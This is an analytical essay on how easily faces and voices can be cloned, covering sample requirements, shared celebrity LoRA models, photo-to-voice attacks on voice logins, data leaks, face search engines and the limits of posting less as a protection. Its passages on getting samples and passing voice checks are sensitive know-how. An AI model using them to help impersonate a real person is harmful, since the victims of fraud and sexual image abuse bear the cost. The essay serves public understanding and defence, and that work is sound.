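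### What more pictures buy

One portrait shows only one side of a head. In *FaithfulFaces*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used several systems to generate a video of a person boxing, which involves fast turns and gloves passing in front of the face. The face distorted visibly in the two openly available systems they show and in Kling, one of the most popular commercial generators. They attribute this to the software having encoded a single view, with no information about the others.

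An attacker could fix this by finding a profile picture, but the Tencent team's system doesn't need one. The team trained it on videos of many people, taking two views of each face and labeling each view with its three angles of rotation (up and down, left and right, and tilt). The system learned to represent two views of the same person similarly and views of different people differently. The user then supplies a single picture of a face, and the system estimates how such a face looks from other angles. It will leave out a scar on the far cheek, but a viewer who has never seen the person from that side won't notice.

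*Beyond Copy-Paste* gives a rough idea of how much an ideal extra picture helps. Scores rose by between 0.01 and 0.06 when the reference frames came from the same clip the model had to reproduce, so that the pose and expression were right. The strongest model on the ordinary test gained least, going from 0.881 to 0.892, while the weakest went from 0.762 to 0.825, so better models seem to need the right picture less.

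Software can also make its own extra pictures. The system in *One Image Is Enough* generates candidate images of the person from one real photo, keeps those that the face recognizer ArcFace rates closest, and fine-tunes itself on them. This raised the score from 0.690 to 0.731. Because ArcFace also selected the training pictures, the gain might have been specific to ArcFace, so the researchers scored the same videos with two recognizers not used in the selection. The gain was larger on both.

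Extra real material helps a generator copy a person's habits more than their features. A neutral passport photo doesn't show how a person smiles, and no still picture shows how they walk, so a generator working from one still has to base both on the people in its training data. ArcFace compares only faces, so a clone can have an identity score of 0.88 and an entirely wrong gait. Family and close colleagues are most likely to notice. *Slot-ID* takes a short video of the face instead of a picture, partly to capture habits like these, and commercial tools accept much more material. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced that the company's Seedance 2.5 video generator takes up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once.

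None of this protects somebody on a video call, because people on calls sit still and face the camera, the view a single portrait covers best.

### Twenty pictures and fifteen minutes

Fine-tuning has remained useful beyond its original purpose because people can share the resulting models. Anyone who downloads one can make new pictures of the person without having any existing ones. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a website where people exchange image generators. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022.

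Four-fifths of these models are LoRA adapters, small add-on files that store the changes made by fine-tuning and leave the original model unaltered. Training one therefore takes far less computing than training a whole model. The descriptions of some of the most popular adapters list about 200 pictures of the person, but many list as few as 20. One online tutorial advertises a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

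Hawkins and colleagues labeled 2,083 models of identifiable people by hand, from Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, and found that 96% depicted women. Of the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai, 46 depicted film and television performers, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult films and 13 internet personalities. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of all the "Celebrity" models as "sexy". On Hugging Face, Hawkins and colleagues found no description that mentioned the consent of the person depicted.

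"Celebrity" is a loose term here. More than a thousand of the models carry an Instagram tag, and one of those depicts a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. One uploader shared 975 models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one each.

Several of the 34,000 models may depict the same film star, so the count doesn't show how many people have been copied. It also leaves out models that people kept private or shared only in closed groups, where one would expect to find those of classmates and former girlfriends. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their figures don't measure how good the likenesses are. Their data end in December 2024. One-picture tools have improved since then, so a person who wants a single image has less reason to train a model.

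### Faces already in the model

Cloning a famous person's face may not require fine-tuning. An image generator trains on billions of captioned pictures from the web, and if enough captions include a person's name, a user can generate that person's face by typing the name.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many pictures of a person an image generator must be trained on to imitate their face. Measuring this directly would mean training many models, each on a different number of pictures of one person, which would cost millions of dollars, so they used a cheaper method. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians of widely varying fame, estimated how often each appeared in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and had it make 1,000 pictures of each from the name alone. They then ranked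 the people by number of training pictures and looked for the point where the resemblance jumped.

For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, the jump in similarity between the generated and real faces came at 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For a later version, it came at 527 and 369. Below the jump, the similarity was close to zero. Fifteen people also rated a sample of the pictures, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the software's scores.

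The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, with a good likeness from only 172 pictures, but Verma and colleagues found another 12,177 under Thandie Newton, the name she had used professionally for years. Some people had a poor likeness despite having plenty of pictures. Cacee Cobb, for example, appeared in 706 but was alone in only six, which apparently made it hard for the model to match her face to her name. Politicians may have a lower threshold than celebrities because they had about twice as many solo pictures.

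These models date from 2022, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that the numbers apply to others, though the principle probably does. Josh Shapiro, a sitting governor, has thousands of captioned press photos, so someone who wants a satirical video of him may well need no sample. Those early models could not imitate a private person with forty captioned pictures online by name, but this gave very little protection, because the user could always supply one of the forty.

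A model's training data can also include voices and moving bodies. According to TechSpot, the Irish director Ruairí Robinson used Seedance 2.0, the version before the current one, to make a clip of AI versions of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. The likenesses in a clip like that could come from reference pictures or from films in the model's training data. ByteDance has since added safeguards, which TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) links to a dispute with the film studios' trade association.

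### A voice from a photograph

Seedance 2.0 also produced the best-known case of a voice apparently cloned without a recording. In February 2026 Pan Tianhong, who runs the Chinese technology channel MediaStorm, uploaded only a photo of his face and got back video with a voice almost identical to his own. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) treated this as a model that works out voices from faces. The same day, ByteDance's Jimeng platform stopped accepting realistic photos or videos of people as references. The statement that TechNode quotes does not mention voices, so the claim that ByteDance suspended a face-to-voice feature is the reporter's interpretation of a broader restriction. ByteDance also began to require a live recording of users' own faces and voices before they could create a digital avatar.

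Pan's demonstration has another possible explanation. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that, from the one photo, the tool also reproduced his office and a rear view of his body, which his face alone could not reveal. Pan is a popular creator who has published a great deal of video, so it is more likely that the model had trained on some of it and the photo was enough to make it reproduce that material. If so, the demonstration is weak evidence that the tool could recreate a private person's voice from a photo.

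Research on that question points to a modest effect. Sex, age and build shape both the face and the voice. The throat and the nasal cavity shape the voice as well, and a photograph does not show them. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Vclip*, who work for the phone maker OPPO, argue that a face alone cannot determine a voice, since many different voices suit the same face equally well. Their system generates 5,000 candidate voices and picks the ten that best suit the photo. They tested it on 500 pairs of faces and voices and compared the results with each person's real voice:

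| Source of the synthetic voice | Similarity to the real voice |
|---|---|
| Candidates not matched to the face | 0.13 |
| Candidates matched to the face | 0.25 |
| A clone from a recording, using the same speech software | 0.59 |

So the photo closed roughly a quarter of the distance between a random voice and a proper clone.

The method is good at producing a voice that people find believable for the face. *TAVID* (2025) reports a listening test in which people rated voices generated from a speaker's face as a better fit for that face than clones made from the person's actual speech. Software that measured resemblance to the real voice ranked the clones higher. Someone who has only seen a person's picture, such as a new online acquaintance, could well accept the invented voice. But a caller imitating a daughter to her mother would do much better with a few seconds of the daughter's speech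 than with a photo.

An attacker can sometimes get past a voice login with only a photo of the account holder. *Can I Hear Your Face?* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called Foice, which uses one photo to estimate the parts of a voice that can be predicted from a face and fills in the rest at random. Repeating this produces as many different voices as the attacker wants. The researchers recruited ten people to set up voice login on dummy WeChat accounts, then played 100 Foice recordings at each account. On average, 29.7% of the recordings were accepted, and every account was opened at least once. WeChat did not limit failed attempts.

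That result has received more attention than it merits. The same team tested Foice on commercial voice-checking services, using photos and recordings of about a thousand well-known people. At the default settings, and again with 100 recordings per person, Foice matched 0.5% of people on Microsoft's service and 5.7% on the one from the Chinese company iFlytek. Cloning from a real recording also had low match rates, 5.5% on Microsoft's service and 2.0% on iFlytek's, but the cloning software followed the 2018 design of Jia and colleagues, and its output was noisy. A photo and a short recording together matched 16.7% of people on Microsoft's service. A photo is therefore more dangerous when added to a bad voice sample than when used in place of a good one. Foice still worked with very blurred photos against the two academic systems on which the team tested this.

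Software for detecting fake speech had trouble with Foice at first. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors on 687 Foice recordings and almost 3,000 real ones. One detector missed 605 of the fakes. Another caught all of them, but only because it labeled nearly everything fake, including 2,563 real recordings. After retraining on Foice speech, three of the four got more than 99% right. For one of those three, retraining also lowered accuracy on fakes from a different speech generator from 38.7% to 3.9%.

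### Ten thousand invented voices

Foice still needs a picture of its target. Some speech software needs only a description, such as "a tired man in his fifties with a trace of a Boston accent", to generate a matching voice. The voice isn't a copy of any particular person's, but many real people fit such a description, and an impersonator may want to sound like one of them.

A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Take a voice matcher that wrongly accepts 1 stranger in 1,000, meaning that for any given person, one unrelated voice in a thousand is close enough to pass. Now generate 10,000 synthetic voices and compare each with that person. If synthetic voices vary as much as strangers' voices do, the expected number that pass is

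10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10

If a matcher accepts 1 stranger in 1,000, about ten of 10,000 generated voices should pass, and the chance that none does is 0.999 raised to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With a matcher that accepts 1 stranger in 100,000, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one match to about 10%. Generating a million voices brings the expected number back to ten and takes only more computing time.

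The rates in this calculation are illustrative, and real ones vary a lot with the matcher and the person. In a similar test, Jiang and colleagues cloned the voices of 34 to 78 strangers of the same sex and about the same age as each of their ten participants, and played the clones at the participant's WeChat login. On average 9.7% passed, roughly a hundred times the rate in the calculation. Knowing a person's age and sex evidently rules out most of the unsuitable voices. With Foice, the share of recordings that passed ranged from 2% for one participant to 65% for another.

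The calculation leaves out how the searcher finds the ten voices among the ten thousand. A voice matcher needs a recording of the real person to compare against, and anyone who has such a recording could clone it. The search would then be useful mainly to a company that wanted to be able to say that no recording went into its product, and whether that would help in court depends on the right of publicity. Without a recording, the searcher needs another way to recognize a match, such as a voice login that allows unlimited attempts, as WeChat's did, or the memory of somebody who knows the voice. A former husband with no recordings of his ex-wife could listen to five seconds of each of the 10,000 voices in about 14 hours, and a decent description of her would shorten the job a lot.

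Imitating a particular private person therefore requires either a sample or a way to recognize a successful imitation. This changes little for faces, because a single picture serves both purposes. It matters more for voices, because people who remember how someone sounds can judge an imitation even if that person has kept every recording offline. For public figures, the model's training data may already include samples, so an imitator would not need to find one.

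A synthetic voice can also resemble a real person's by chance, without anyone searching for a match. This makes the resemblance in David Greene's dispute with Google weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. If an unrelated voice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing for any given person's, the male voice in NotebookLM is unlikely to pass for Greene's by accident. But Greene is one of many broadcasters whose listeners know them by ear. If there are a thousand of them, a new synthetic voice will on average pass for one, and that broadcaster's friends will be the ones who write in. The same holds if Google's voice comes from a paid actor, as the company says. A voice matcher could show that the two voices are alike, which Greene's friends have already noticed, but not whether anyone copied him. Evidence about which recordings Google trained on could settle that, but only Google has it.

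## How much of a person is already recorded, and who holds it

Many voice clones need only a few seconds of speech, and many face clones only a single picture. A person's exposure therefore depends less on how much they have posted than on whether a given attacker can get a sample that small.

### What counts as exposure

A person's exposure to an attacker consists of the recordings and pictures of that person that the attacker can obtain and that meet the sample requirement for what the attacker wants to make. It therefore depends on both the attacker and the purpose. When one good sample is enough, a single usable recording or picture exposes a person almost as much as many would.

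A woman with no social media accounts may still have a voicemail greeting, a recorded webinar and thirty seconds in a cousin's wedding video. A former colleague who wanted to fake one frightened sentence in her voice could ring her voicemail or download the webinar. If the colleague wanted to sell audiobooks in her voice, the greeting would be useless and only the webinar might work. A stranger abroad with her phone number could reach the greeting but may never learn that the webinar exists.

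Fame is a poor guide to how much of a person's speech has been recorded. A novelist who refuses interviews may have millions of readers and almost no recordings of their voice, while a parish clerk whose council streams its meetings has hours of recordings online. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) sorted 569 reported voice-cloning incidents by victim. They found that 235 involved the general public, compared with 150 for high-profile people and 112 for celebrities. Some victims in those 235 incidents, like the mother in the phone call case, may have lost money to a cloned voice instead of having their own voice copied, so the count doesn't show that attackers copy ordinary people's voices most often.

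Someone can leave a large data trail, such as ten years of card payments, location records and typed posts, that contains no recorded speech. The trail still helps a scammer impersonating a daughter, because it may show who her mother is and how to phone her.

### What people post themselves

In the UK, 49% of adults on social media now post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, according to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom changed its survey method in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The share of people adding new samples of their voice or face is presumably lower than 49%, because typed comments contain neither. Some of the people Ofcom interviews at length each year now prefer posts that expire, such as Instagram Stories. An expiring post limits what someone can find a year later,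 but any follower can record the screen before it expires.

The most quoted figure on voices is from the security firm McAfee, which found that 55% of US adults share their voice online or in recorded notes at least once a week. This figure combines public videos and private messages, and the two expose people to very different attackers. Private messages probably account for much of it. Michigan Public (2023) reported a survey in which 43% of 18- to 29-year-olds used voice notes at least weekly, and cited WhatsApp's figure of seven billion voice messages a day.

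A voice note is stored on the recipient's phone, where a stranger can't reach it unless the recipient forwards it or loses control of the phone. But a woman's ex-boyfriend may have two years of her voice notes, recorded close to the microphone and in many moods, which makes them better samples for cloning than most of what she has made public.

### What relatives, schools and employers post

Parents are the best-studied example of people who post someone else. In late 2025 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,028 parents in Ireland and 1,019 in France for the two countries' data protection regulators. O’Leary and Marechal (2026), in *DPC & CNIL Sharenting Research*, report the results:

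| | Ireland | France |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who shared something about their children online in the past year | 75% | 71% |
| Of those, shared photos | 90% | 86% |
| Of those, shared videos | 64% | 56% |
| Of those, typically include other relatives or friends | 44% | 42% |
| Of those, say anyone could typically see the posts | 8% | 7% |

By multiplication, about 48% of the Irish parents and 40% of the French parents shared video of their children that year, but only about 6% and 5% typically posted publicly. A stranger searching the web would therefore find little of most of these children through their parents.

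A classmate is better placed to see what parents post about a child. Among Irish parents who restrict their audience, 17% include other parents, whose children may well be in the same class, and 22% include work colleagues. Adults who never post can also appear in this material, since over 40% of the parents who share typically include other relatives or friends in their posts.

The University of Southampton's *Researchers campaign to raise awareness of ‘sharenting’ dangers* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 UK parents, 45% of whom post photos or videos of their children on social media. The figure is probably lower than the Irish one partly because the Irish survey also counted WhatsApp. Privacy settings don't always keep such posts within the audience a parent chose. The criminologist Pamela Ugwudike, who led the research, points out that when a parent tags someone in a post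 meant for friends, the tagged person's friends can see it, copy it and share it again.

Schools, sports clubs and employers also publish pictures of people, usually with better lighting and a name underneath. The boys in the Lancaster case allegedly used some of these. An attacker may also be a coworker who hears the person speak, and some jobs, such as a school principal's, require speaking in front of staff. Sharma and colleagues describe a case in which Baltimore police arrested a high school's athletic director, accusing him of cloning the principal's voice to fabricate racist and antisemitic remarks.

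Pictures posted for other purposes can end up in datasets such as *CommonPool*, a huge list of links to captioned web images that developers use to train image models. The list marks where faces appear so that software can blur them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) estimates that these marks miss at least 100 million images of faces, and that the set includes at least 136,000 images of résumés. The audit also found children's names and faces. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the site refused access. Taking a picture down therefore keeps it from later downloaders, but not from anyone who already has a copy.

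### What services keep

Banks and insurers record calls, and phone companies store voicemail. Voice assistants collect a lot of speech. The people whose voice searches Google used to train its 2018 voice-cloning system had each made about 2,000. Lawsuits filed in August 2026 accuse Apple, Meta and seven other technology companies of training AI models on people's recordings without consent, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026).

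Job applicants have even less choice, because they may lose the job if they refuse to be filmed. HireVue, which runs video interviews for employers, agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle a biometric privacy suit. According to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers Illinois residents who completed an interview between January 2017 and June 2026, and claimants could expect about $150 each.

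When one participant uses a meeting recorder, everyone in the meeting is recorded. *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, by the lawyer Ruehr, describes litigation claiming that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations, and a complaint that Granola's notetaking bot joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. Courts have not yet established most of this. Even if every allegation is true, training a general model on someone's speech is very different from cloning that person, and a scammer can't simply look through Otter's files. Recordings held by a company add to a person's exposure mainly through its staff, contractors and security failures.

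### When recordings leak

A recent example is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. Every candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, according to Contrary Research. Even if the agent does half the talking, that leaves ten minutes of the candidate's speech, about as much as Chen and colleagues' long-clip system could use to copy the rhythm and melody of a person's speech.

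In late March 2026, hackers broke into the AI startup Mercor through LiteLLM, open-source software that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM to steal login credentials. Mercor confirmed the breach. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data and posted samples. The samples included two videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI.

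The number of leaked interviews is disputed. One complaint alleges that the hackers took about three terabytes of video and identity-verification data, including interview recordings and government identification documents, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April. Mercor, which has signed up nearly five million experts, says the breach reached sensitive data on "only a very limited subset" of them. It also says it has found no evidence of fraudulent use, and it denies the plaintiffs' claims, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

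Both accounts could be right. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold 3,000 hours, or 9,000 interviews of 20 minutes. That is less than 0.2% of five million people. Even if heavier compression fit five times as many interviews, the share would be under 1%. For the people in those videos, the leak would be unusually bad because it allegedly exposed their face, voice, identity documents and contact details together.

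People's photos can also leak from a service they have never used. In August 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding more than 9 million image files, about 450 gigabytes, in a database with no password. It belonged to ClarityCheck, which lets users upload a photo to find out who is in it, according to The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*. Information Security Buzz reports that Fowler thought some of the images came from dating accounts, private profiles and screenshots, and that some showed children. ClarityCheck's terms promise deletion after 14 days, but Fowler found older files. Whether anyone else opened the database is unknown.

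### Recording the person directly

An attacker who can't find a recording of someone's voice can call them and record one. A person who answers "Hello? Yes, this is Anna, who's calling?" has spoken for roughly three seconds, and phone-quality sound may be good enough for a clone that will also be heard over the phone.

It is hard to say how often criminals do this. The nearest evidence comes from 187 people, about half of them voice actors, who sent Sharma and colleagues their own accounts of voice misuse. Voice actors described refusing vague casting calls that asked for auditions longer than 60 seconds, which they regard as voice harvesting. Some said their voices from auditions or game roles had been used in pornographic material. A member of the public worried that remote job interviewers might be collecting voices, but said they needed a job.

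The FBI and its foreign partners warned in September 2026 about WaterPlum, a North Korean hacking group that approaches technology workers with fake job offers and uses AI face swaps. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns US IT Workers as North Korean Hackers 'WaterPlum' Use AI* (2026) reports at least 30,000 infected devices and $10.71 million in stolen cryptocurrency. The group was trying to steal money rather than voices, but any interviewer who keeps an applicant talking on camera for half an hour can record an excellent sample of the applicant's voice and face.

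### Finding pictures that carry no name

Most pictures of a private person have no name attached. Searching Google for a woman's name won't find her in her cousin's wedding album if the only caption is "what a day!!" A face search engine will find her if the album is public and the engine has indexed it. The user uploads one photo, the software compares it with an index of images from across the web, and the results link to the pages where similar faces appear.

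PimEyes, which two Polish programmers founded in 2017, is the best-known face search engine open to the public. It finds photos that people did not know existed, such as ones taken when they were in the background at a restaurant or concert, according to Michigan Public (2023). Some of its results show the wrong person, which is a problem for police work but hardly matters to a cloner who knows what the target looks like.

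PimEyes's chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, denies that the company does biometric matching and says it holds 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" of general visual features, such as shapes and colors, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes new tool will be able to search billions of faces*. He says the aim is to find web pages where a face appears, not to identify anyone. But those pages can still identify the person, since a staff page or a list of race results often prints the name beside the face. The company has also claimed not to crawl social media, yet *Face recognition for the masses* reports that images from Instagram, Twitter and YouTube have appeared in its results.

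In July 2025 PimEyes was planning to extend its face search to videos. Somebody with only a photo of a woman could then find a video in which she speaks and take a voice sample from it. *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) warned that recordings nobody could search at the time might later become searchable through face or speaker recognition. Its researchers used a public speaker-recognition tool to search public recordings for the speaker who sounded most like a chosen target, so searching by voice is possible in principle.

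Some face-search engines are closed to ordinary attackers. Clearview AI, which several European regulators have fined, advertises a collection of more than 70 billion public images but offers it to police, government agencies and the military, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*.

One facial recognition search engine deletes a person's photos on request, but only after the person uploads another image to match against, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition search engine claims 50k new photos of missing people*. Similarly, *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take* (2021) points out that a social network can't apply the privacy wishes of people in the background of a photo until it has identified them.

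### What deleting clips achieves

How much does it help to take recordings down? The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that forty short clips of a woman are online in forty unrelated places, that any one of them is enough for a clone, and that a particular attacker has a 10% chance of finding each, independently of the rest. With *n* clips, the chance of finding at least one is

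P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

For forty clips, that gives 98.5%. The right-hand column is for the case where all the clips are instead on one profile, which the attacker has a 10% chance of finding.

| Clips left online | Found independently | All on one profile |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98.5% | 10% |
| 10 (30 deleted) | 65% | 10% |
| 4 (36 deleted) | 34% | 10% |
| 1 (39 deleted) | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Deleting three-quarters of the woman's forty scattered clips still leaves the attacker more likely than not to find one. When cloning a voice took thirty minutes of speech, she might have had only one recording long enough, perhaps a lecture. Deleting it would have cut the attacker's chance of finding a usable recording from 10% to zero, and she wouldn't have needed to delete any of the clips.

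Someone who finds one clip of a person usually finds others with it. Anyone who finds her Instagram profile, for example, can see every video on it, so removing 39 of 40 doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one. Making the profile private or deleting it hides all 40 from strangers, so it makes more sense for her to count the places where she appears than the clips.

The chances are also unequal. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the attacker's chances of finding each recording, the formula becomes

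P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If the attacker is certain to reach even one recording, one of the brackets is zero and P is 100%, whatever the others are. If she recorded her voicemail greeting in her own voice, P is 100% for anyone who has her number. She can replace the greeting with the phone company's standard message in about a minute. P is also 100% for her ex-boyfriend, who has her voice notes on his phone, and she can't count on getting those back.

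## Does posting less protect anyone?

The advice to post less rests on an argument that the people giving it rarely spell out:

1. A clone needs a sample of the person.
2. The attacker would take the sample from material that the person could have withheld.
3. Withholding that material leaves the attacker with less than the clone requires.
4. An attacker who finds too little gives up or does less harm.

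Therefore, withholding recordings and pictures lowers the person's risk.

Withholding prevents an attack only if all four steps hold for that attack. If each step holds for 70% of the attacks in which the earlier steps hold, withholding prevents 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, of attacks. At 50% for each step, it prevents about 6%. These percentages are only illustrations, but withholding can fail against most attacks even when each step usually holds.

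How well the steps work depends on the attacker. A scammer working through thousands of families wants whichever one is easiest to fool. Another stranger may target one person, such as a chief executive whose staff can wire money. The attacker may also be someone the person knows, such as a classmate or an ex-husband, or a company with recordings it made for another purpose.

| Attacker | Needs a sample? | Could the person have withheld it? | Would too little remain? | What the attacker does without one |
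|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer working through many families | No, though a clone helps | Sometimes | Only for people with almost nothing public | Tries another family, or uses any sobbing voice |
| Stranger after one person | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Phones the person and records the call |
| Acquaintance | Yes | Rarely | Almost never | Takes a picture or makes a recording |
| Company with recordings | Yes, and already has one | Only by refusing the job or the service | No | Uses somebody else's voice |

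### Fake grandchildren before cloning

Scammers posing as grandchildren were taking people's money before software could imitate a real grandchild. In December 2018 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reported that people aged 70 and over were sending thousands of dollars in cash to callers who posed as a loved one in trouble. In about half of these complaints, the caller claimed to be in jail or other legal trouble. According to an FTC alert that the Town of Granby, Massachusetts, shared with residents, people reported losing $41 million to fake relatives and friends in twelve months, up from $26 million the year before. People aged 70 and over who paid in cash reported a median loss of $9,000.

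Those callers almost certainly did not use voice clones, since even Google's research system of that year could not yet pass for the real speaker. They relied on urgency and a poor phone connection, and probably on grandmothers who supplied the missing name themselves. Losses rose by more than half in a year without cloning, so a rise in such scams today isn't in itself evidence that cloning caused it.

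A clone does seem to help scammers, however. *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list* (Cao, 2026) describes a case from Huangshi, in central China. A woman named Ding answered her landline and heard her grandson say tearfully that he had injured a classmate and needed 40,000 yuan, about $5,500, to settle the matter. A man named Wu came to her door for the cash. To remove any doubt, he phoned the "grandson" in front of her so she could hear the voice again, and she lost 20,000 yuan. Wu swindled three elderly people out of a total of 60,000 yuan, and in November 2025 a court sentenced him to two years and one month in prison. A young male accomplice might have managed the first call without a clone, but the second would have been much riskier because Ding was listening for anything odd.

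Wang Bin, a senior judge at China's top court, says that scams using cloned faces and voices succeed more often than traditional ones. Cao reports no figures to support this, but it is plausible because listeners in experiments often mistook a clone for the original. So a sample of someone's face or voice improves a scammer's odds but isn't essential, and withholding it can remove only that improvement.

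### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) has the most detailed American count, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million. In these, scammers use AI to write chat messages or to make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive seems to recommend a scheme. Frauds on businesses, typically through fake messages from a boss, accounted for $30 million. Distress scams, in which a supposed relative calls in an emergency, cost victims just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the total.

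Advice to post less therefore addresses a very small part of the losses Americans report from AI-assisted fraud. Making an ordinary person's Instagram account private doesn't stop a scammer from faking a video of a billionaire.

The true losses must be higher. The FTC says that reported fraud losses are only a fraction of actual ones, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. But people underreport investment scams too, and the FBI says many victims of those scams don't realize how far AI may be involved, so the share lost to distress scams may not be far off. The $5 million might even overstate losses to cloning, because the FBI doesn't say how many distress callers used a cloned voice.

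Broader figures are even less useful for this purpose. The FTC (2026) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, and journalists sometimes cite such totals alongside stories about relatives' cloned voices. But the total includes scams that don't need a cloned voice, such as text messages from people posing as toll agencies.

WFTV's *AI voice cloning scams cost victims millions* reports that these scams cost victims more than $5 million in 2025 and credits the figure to new research by the security company Trend Micro. The number matches the FBI's figure for distress scams, and Money's *The Scam Targeting Grandparents That Cost Victims More Than $5 Million* credits it to the FBI. Both articles appear to use the same FBI figure, which WFTV presents as covering voice cloning alone.

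According to Saleem (2026), in *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000*, Chinese authorities are warning that scammers can clone a relative's voice from five seconds of audio, and some victims have lost as much as 4.3 million yuan. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning and Scam Ads Lead to Financial Harm in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the 4.3 million yuan was lost in ten minutes. The newspaper Nanhai Today had already reported the same loss in the same ten minutes in *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (2023), which also told readers that rumors of a nationwide outbreak of AI fraud were false.

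The sum almost certainly comes from a case that police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, publicized in May 2023. China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023) reports that a company's legal representative, surnamed Guo, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like a friend and wanted to route a 4.3 million yuan bid through Guo's company account. The bank and police stopped 3.37 million yuan of the transfer, more than three-quarters of it. The fraudster used a faked face to ask for a business favor and did not pose as a relative in distress. The article doesn't mention a five-second sample.

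### Where strangers get a voice or a face

The usual account of how strangers get voice samples comes from people like Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer whom Cao quotes. Xu says fraudsters take a few seconds of speech from a short-video platform, clone the user's voice and call the user's family. The method is workable, but Xu describes it in general terms. Cao doesn't report where the scammers got the grandsons' voices in the Huangshi case or in a similar one in Beijing, where a woman surnamed Zhang handed over 80,000 yuan.

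According to Gao Shan of the Beijing police, the fraudsters typically obtain personal information through illegal channels, then ring landlines, because those usually don't show the caller's number. Criminals also trade such data in bulk. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) describes a network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 moving face videos to get past facial recognition checks, in an operation that involved illegally traded personal data. If the faces came from that trade, as seems likely, people could have been copied even if all their social media accounts were private.

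A stranger who finds no recordings of someone online can phone them instead. NBC Palm Springs (2026) advises people to let unfamiliar calls go to voicemail, because scammers try to draw out snippets of speech for later use. This works with the phone company's standard greeting, but a greeting in the person's own voice gives the caller several clean seconds of it.

For people with clips in many places, deleting most of them changes little, because one remaining clip is usually enough to make a clone. A scammer with a long list of families will probably move on if they find nothing quickly. That benefits the person who withheld their recordings, but the next family on the list then gets the call. If nearly everyone withheld their recordings, scammers could go back to having a sobbing stranger pose as the relative, as in 2018.

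A company that holds recordings seldom cares whose voice it has. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage could have kept their voices from Lovo only by turning down paid work, and Lovo would presumably have found two other actors. Similarly, a bank customer who objects to recorded calls can either accept them or find another bank.

### Partners, colleagues and classmates

Fraud tables are a poor measure of AI-made sexual images. The FBI received 355 AI-related complaints from people aged 17 or younger in 2025, with total losses of $126,391. A girl whose classmate makes a nude image of her usually loses no money, and her family is more likely to go to the school or the local police than to a federal website for internet crime.

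Surveys of victims are more informative. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. They asked respondents whether, since they turned 18, anyone had taken, altered, stolen, shared or threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them without permission. 22.6% said yes to at least one, and 8.0% said someone had digitally altered an image of their face or body to make it nude or sexual. That wording covers crude cut-and-paste edits as well as AI. In an earlier survey they cite, the figure for deepfakes specifically was 1.2%.

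Most of the victims knew the person responsible, and in almost half of cases it was a current or former partner. Women were more likely than men to name a current partner (23.6% versus 15.2%). Men more often named a work colleague, though only 4.4% did.

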